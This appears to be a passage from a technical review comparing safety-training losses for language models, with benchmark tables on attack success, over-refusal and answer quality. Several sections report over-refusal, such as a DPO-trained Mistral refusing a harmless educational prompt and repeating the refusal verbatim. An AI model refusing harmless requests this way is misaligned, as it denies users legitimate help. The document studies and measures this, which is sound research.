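| | AdvBench | 42.6% | 5.6% | 1.7% | 22.6% | 11.2% |
| | SORRY-Bench | 39.3% | 4.1% | 4.3% | 29.9% | 10.1% |
| Over-refusal | XSTest | 4.2% | 25.3% | 17.7% | 7.1% | 7.4% |
| | OR-Bench | 1.9% | 31.7% | 20.6% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Quality | Arena-Hard | 3.72 | 3.36 | 2.01 | 3.55 | 3.88 |
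| | AlpacaEval | 4.31 | 3.93 | 3.15 | 4.30 | 4.37 |
| | MT-Bench | 4.11 | 3.79 | 2.95 | 4.09 | 4.24 |

DPO and SafeDPO were the safest, but they refused many harmless requests and wrote worse answers. IPO kept most of the fine-tuned model's quality but improved safety much less. Suan was nearly as safe as DPO and refused about as few harmless requests as IPO.

Given an OR-Bench prompt about how to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes, the Mistral model trained with DPO refused, then repeated its refusal word for word. The SafeDPO model also refused, while the Suan model gave a list of steps.

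SafeDPO's attack success rates need careful interpretation, because its Arena-Hard score on Gemma 2 was 1.55, about the same as before any fine-tuning. A model that gives useless answers to ordinary requests may also give useless answers to harmful ones, which could lower its attack success rate.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca had made the models less safe. It raised Qwen3's attack success rate on AdvBench from 2.1% to 18.7%, and Suan then lowered it to 11.9%, reversing less than half of the increase.

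Results for individual models vary more than the averages do. Each cell in the next table gives the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench, then the over-refusal rate on OR-Bench, both in per cent.

| Model | Fine-tuned | DPO | SafeDPO | IPO | Suan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 38.4 / 1.8 | 4.7 / 45.4 | 2.2 / 26.7 | 22.3 / 5.6 | 9.9 / 3.7 |
| Falcon3 7B | 39.1 / 1.5 | 3.2 / 29.1 | 4.3 / 10.9 | 35.5 / 2.9 | 7.7 / 3.7 |
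| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8 / 1.9 | 2.8 / 29.9 | 4.2 / 21.9 | 10.4 / 2.5 | 9.1 / 3.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.3 / 2.0 | 5.6 / 11.1 | 3.2 / 18.9 | 36.3 / 3.0 | 15.5 / 3.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.9 / 1.7 | 3.2 / 34.6 | 7.6 / 19.4 | 35.5 / 4.4 | 10.4 / 5.0 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 39.5 / 1.6 | 4.1 / 33.8 | 3.1 / 22.3 | 27.1 / 3.8 | 8.8 / 3.5 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 37.2 / 2.1 | 3.8 / 38.2 | 3.9 / 24.1 | 32.8 / 4.9 | 8.3 / 4.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 42.3 / 2.4 | 5.2 / 31.5 | 5.8 / 20.8 | 38.9 / 5.2 | 11.2 / 4.8 |

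Suan's results on further tests were less favourable. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, average accuracy was 59.0% after fine-tuning, 58.3% after IPO, 57.7% after Suan, 54.6% after DPO and 49.9% after SafeDPO. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Suan lowered Mistral's accuracy from 78.7% to 66.8%, a larger drop than with DPO. On NoveltyBench, which measures how varied and useful a model's answers are, Suan's and IPO's answers were equally useful on average, but Suan's were more varied.

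Cherednichenko and Klypa also trained the models on 50,000 HH-RLHF pairs and scored them on AlpacaEval. Each method's eight scores equal its PKU-SafeRLHF scores multiplied by a constant (0.88 for DPO, 0.84 for SafeDPO, 0.90 for IPO and 0.92 for Suan). All 32 scores match to two decimal places. Separately trained models are very unlikely to produce this pattern by chance, and the paper does not comment on it. The HH-RLHF scores therefore cannot count as evidence from a second dataset, and they are a reason to wait for a replication before relying on the PKU-SafeRLHF scores.

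### Is the loss shape responsible?

DPO, SafeDPO and Suan's preference term all use the logistic function, yet they gave some of the best and worst results in the table. These results are therefore not good evidence that the logistic loss causes over-refusal or that the squared loss prevents it. SafeDPO refused fewer harmless requests than DPO but lost far more quality.

IPO's loss had the same shape throughout, but its attack success rate on SORRY-Bench was 10.4% with Llama 3.1 and 36.3% with Gemma 2, which suggests that its settings explain the difference. With Llama 3.1, IPO almost matched Suan on safety and refused slightly fewer harmless requests on OR-Bench.

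Cherednichenko and Klypa ran each baseline with the default settings from its original paper. The IPO paper tested only policies with three possible responses, so it has no default for a language model, and *Suan* does not give the value used. If τ was 0.1, IPO's target was a log-ratio difference of 5. At that difference, DPO with β at 0.1 still gives a pair three quarters of its starting weight. IPO could have kept quality and gained little safety because it stopped sooner. Each loss needs its own setting, and a lower τ might have increased both safety and over-refusal.

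Suan had more tuning. Its τ was chosen by comparing five values on Llama 3.1 using MaliciousInstruct, XSTest and AlpacaEval, which also appear in the final results. This probably helped little, because the five values gave similar scores. The AlpacaEval scores ranged from 4.51 to 4.60, while the final table gives 4.46 for the same model at the chosen settings. The noise is therefore larger than the effect of τ and about twice Suan's average lead over the fine-tuned models on AlpacaEval, but much smaller than its 0.45-point lead over DPO.

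The best evidence that Suan has a real advantage is a sweep over β with Llama 3.1, in which it beat DPO and SafeDPO on over-refusal and quality at every value tested. At β = 0.01, DPO's output degenerated so badly that its attack success rate was no longer informative. The sweep leaves out IPO, covers one model, and does not vary the learning rate, which was the same for every loss.

If the advantage is real, it could come from the pull on each response, the early end of the push, or the length of the responses. Length matters because Suan's first term uses total log-probabilities. If every token has a log-probability of −1, a 50-token refusal is already e^150 times as probable as a 200-token unsafe response, so the pair has almost no weight. Pairs in which the safe response is longer keep nearly full weight. Suan may therefore learn less from short refusals than from longer safe answers,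 which would reduce over-refusal. The paper does not test this. Adding the separate pull to ordinary DPO would show how much of the benefit comes from that term alone.

### An earlier comparison with IPO on the other side

Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, trained Falcon 11B with a wider range of losses on 47,077 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to judge the answers to ALERT, a large set of harmful prompts, and to an adversarial version of it with jailbreaks and misleading additions. The last column gives accuracy on IFEval, the instruction-following test.

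| Loss | Safety rate | Attack success, adversarial prompts | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 64.4% | 45.6% | 38.7% |
| DPO | 99.3% | 1.0% | 37.3% |
| Robust DPO | 99.9% | 0.1% | 38.7% |
| IPO | 99.9% | 0.1% | 27.4% |
| SLiC | 99.8% | 0.4% | 36.0% |
| KTO | 98.7% | 1.1% | 36.3% |
| ORPO | 66.4% | 33.1% | not reported |

The model trained with IPO was among the safest here but lost the most instruction-following ability, the reverse of IPO's result in *Suan*. IPO's loss has the same shape in both studies, so the difference must come from the setting of τ, the preference pairs, the model or the tests. Alami and colleagues do not report a search over β or τ for each loss.

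ORPO barely helped with ordinary harmful prompts, which is consistent with its formula, where the supervised term dominates when λ is small. Robust DPO, which assumes that a fixed share of labels is wrong, matched IPO's safety without any drop in its IFEval score. This suggests that very high safety doesn't have to weaken instruction-following.

Alami and colleagues emphasise a loss of mathematical ability, but the model solved only 1.2% of the test problems to begin with, so it had little ability to lose. They recommend noise contrastive alignment as the best balance. It scored 98.0% on safety, 1.5% on mathematics and 37.1% on IFEval, but robust DPO scored higher on safety and IFEval. They did not measure over-refusal, which is a serious gap when several models give almost no unsafe answers. Some of IPO's failures on IFEval could be needless refusals.

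### Safety as a second step

Wachi and colleagues avoid merging the two labels. Their method, SACPO, trains for helpfulness first and for safety second. Let r be the helpfulness reward, g a safety score and λ the weight on safety. The best policy for the combined reward r + λg is proportional to:

π_ref(y | x) × exp(r/β) × exp(λg/β)

The first two factors give the best policy for helpfulness alone, up to a constant for each prompt. The second step can therefore use the helpful model as its reference model, with a penalty strength of β/λ, which is 0.025 if β is 0.1 and λ is 4. This factorisation works for the KL divergence but would fail with most other penalties. In theory, the order of the steps makes no difference.

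The experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, and GPT-4 compared the results with that model's answers. Using DPO for both the helpfulness and safety steps beat Safe RLHF, a reinforcement learning method with separate reward and safety models, on both measures. Using KTO for helpfulness and DPO for safety also worked well, but DPO followed by KTO did significantly worse than using DPO twice.

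Wachi and colleagues guess that KTO is unsuited to safety training but leave the cause open. KTO gives little weight to responses far on the wrong side, but this is not an obvious explanation, because every implicit reward returns to zero when the helpful model becomes the reference. Alami and colleagues' results also count against a general weakness, since KTO was almost as safe as DPO and had a lower jailbreak success rate (1.9% compared with 3.1%).

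Reversing the order of the steps usually gave similar results, but the results differed clearly when the second step used a penalty strength of 0.01. This is another case in which training does not reach the theoretical optimum.

### Cutting both responses to the same length

In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) change the data rather than the loss. Their method, POET, cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. This gives more weight in the margin to the opening of a response, which largely determines the rest.

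Shortening the responses preserves their ranking only if the better response is already better at the cut. Xiao and colleagues tested this on general preference data by completing the shortened responses and scoring the results. The ranking stayed the same in 91% to 98% of pairs, depending on the data.

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, with the safer response as the preferred one. On AdvBench, POET raised Mistral's safety rate from 45.2% to 82.1% and Llama's from 78.3% to 87.3%. The POET paper's explanation is that a refusal and a harmful answer usually differ within the first few words.

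The cut also removes a possible source of displacement. If a 30-token refusal is paired with a 300-token harmful answer, ordinary DPO lowers the probability of all 300 tokens, and the last 270 have no counterpart in the refusal. After the cut, both responses have 30 tokens. However, emphasising the opening words more could teach the model to begin with a refusal whenever a request sounds dangerous. The safety experiment includes no harmless prompts, so it cannot rule this out.

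### The same loss, different results

Most of these studies include DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, so comparing them can show how much results depend on factors other than the loss. The last column gives the safety rate after DPO.

| Study | Starting model | Pairs | Test | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Safer response preferred | AdvBench | 45.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | All, with both labels | SafeRLHF prompts | 55.4% |
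| Xiao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Safer response preferred | AdvBench | 78.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Safe over unsafe only | SafeRLHF prompts | 95.8% |
| Cherednichenko and Klypa | Llama 3.1 8B | Safe over unsafe | AdvBench | 96.9% |
| Alami and colleagues | Falcon 11B | Safer response preferred | ALERT | 99.3% |

Two similar Llama models trained with the same loss on the same dataset differ by almost 19 points on the same benchmark. The range across studies is far larger than the gap between DPO and IPO in either comparison. The choice of pairs probably explains part of this range, but not all of it, since Falcon did best with a selection rule much like the one that left Mistral at 45.2%.

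The choice of preference pairs may also explain part of DPO's poor quality in *Suan*. Cherednichenko and Klypa appear to have trained it on safe responses paired with unsafe ones, the same selection that made the model much less helpful in Xu and colleagues' study. They also skipped the fine-tuning on safe responses that had helped DPO in that study, dismissing it as an unconvincing remedy. All four losses had the same mismatched reference model, but Suan's preference term does not use it.

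The collapse at β = 0.01 also depends on the setup. DPO lost quality at that value in the summarisation experiments by Tang and colleagues too. But Wachi and colleagues used 0.01 for DPO when safety came first, and their models remained competitive. The learning rate and the length of the run also affect how far the policy drifts at a low β.

The studies agree more on DPO's side effects. It made models safer in all of them, but it reduced helpfulness or text quality in most of those that checked, unless the developers chose the pairs carefully or fine-tuned the model on good responses first. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, describe severe overfitting in DPO safety training. They attribute it to models understanding one response in a pair better than the other, and compensate by adjusting how strongly training optimises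 each response.
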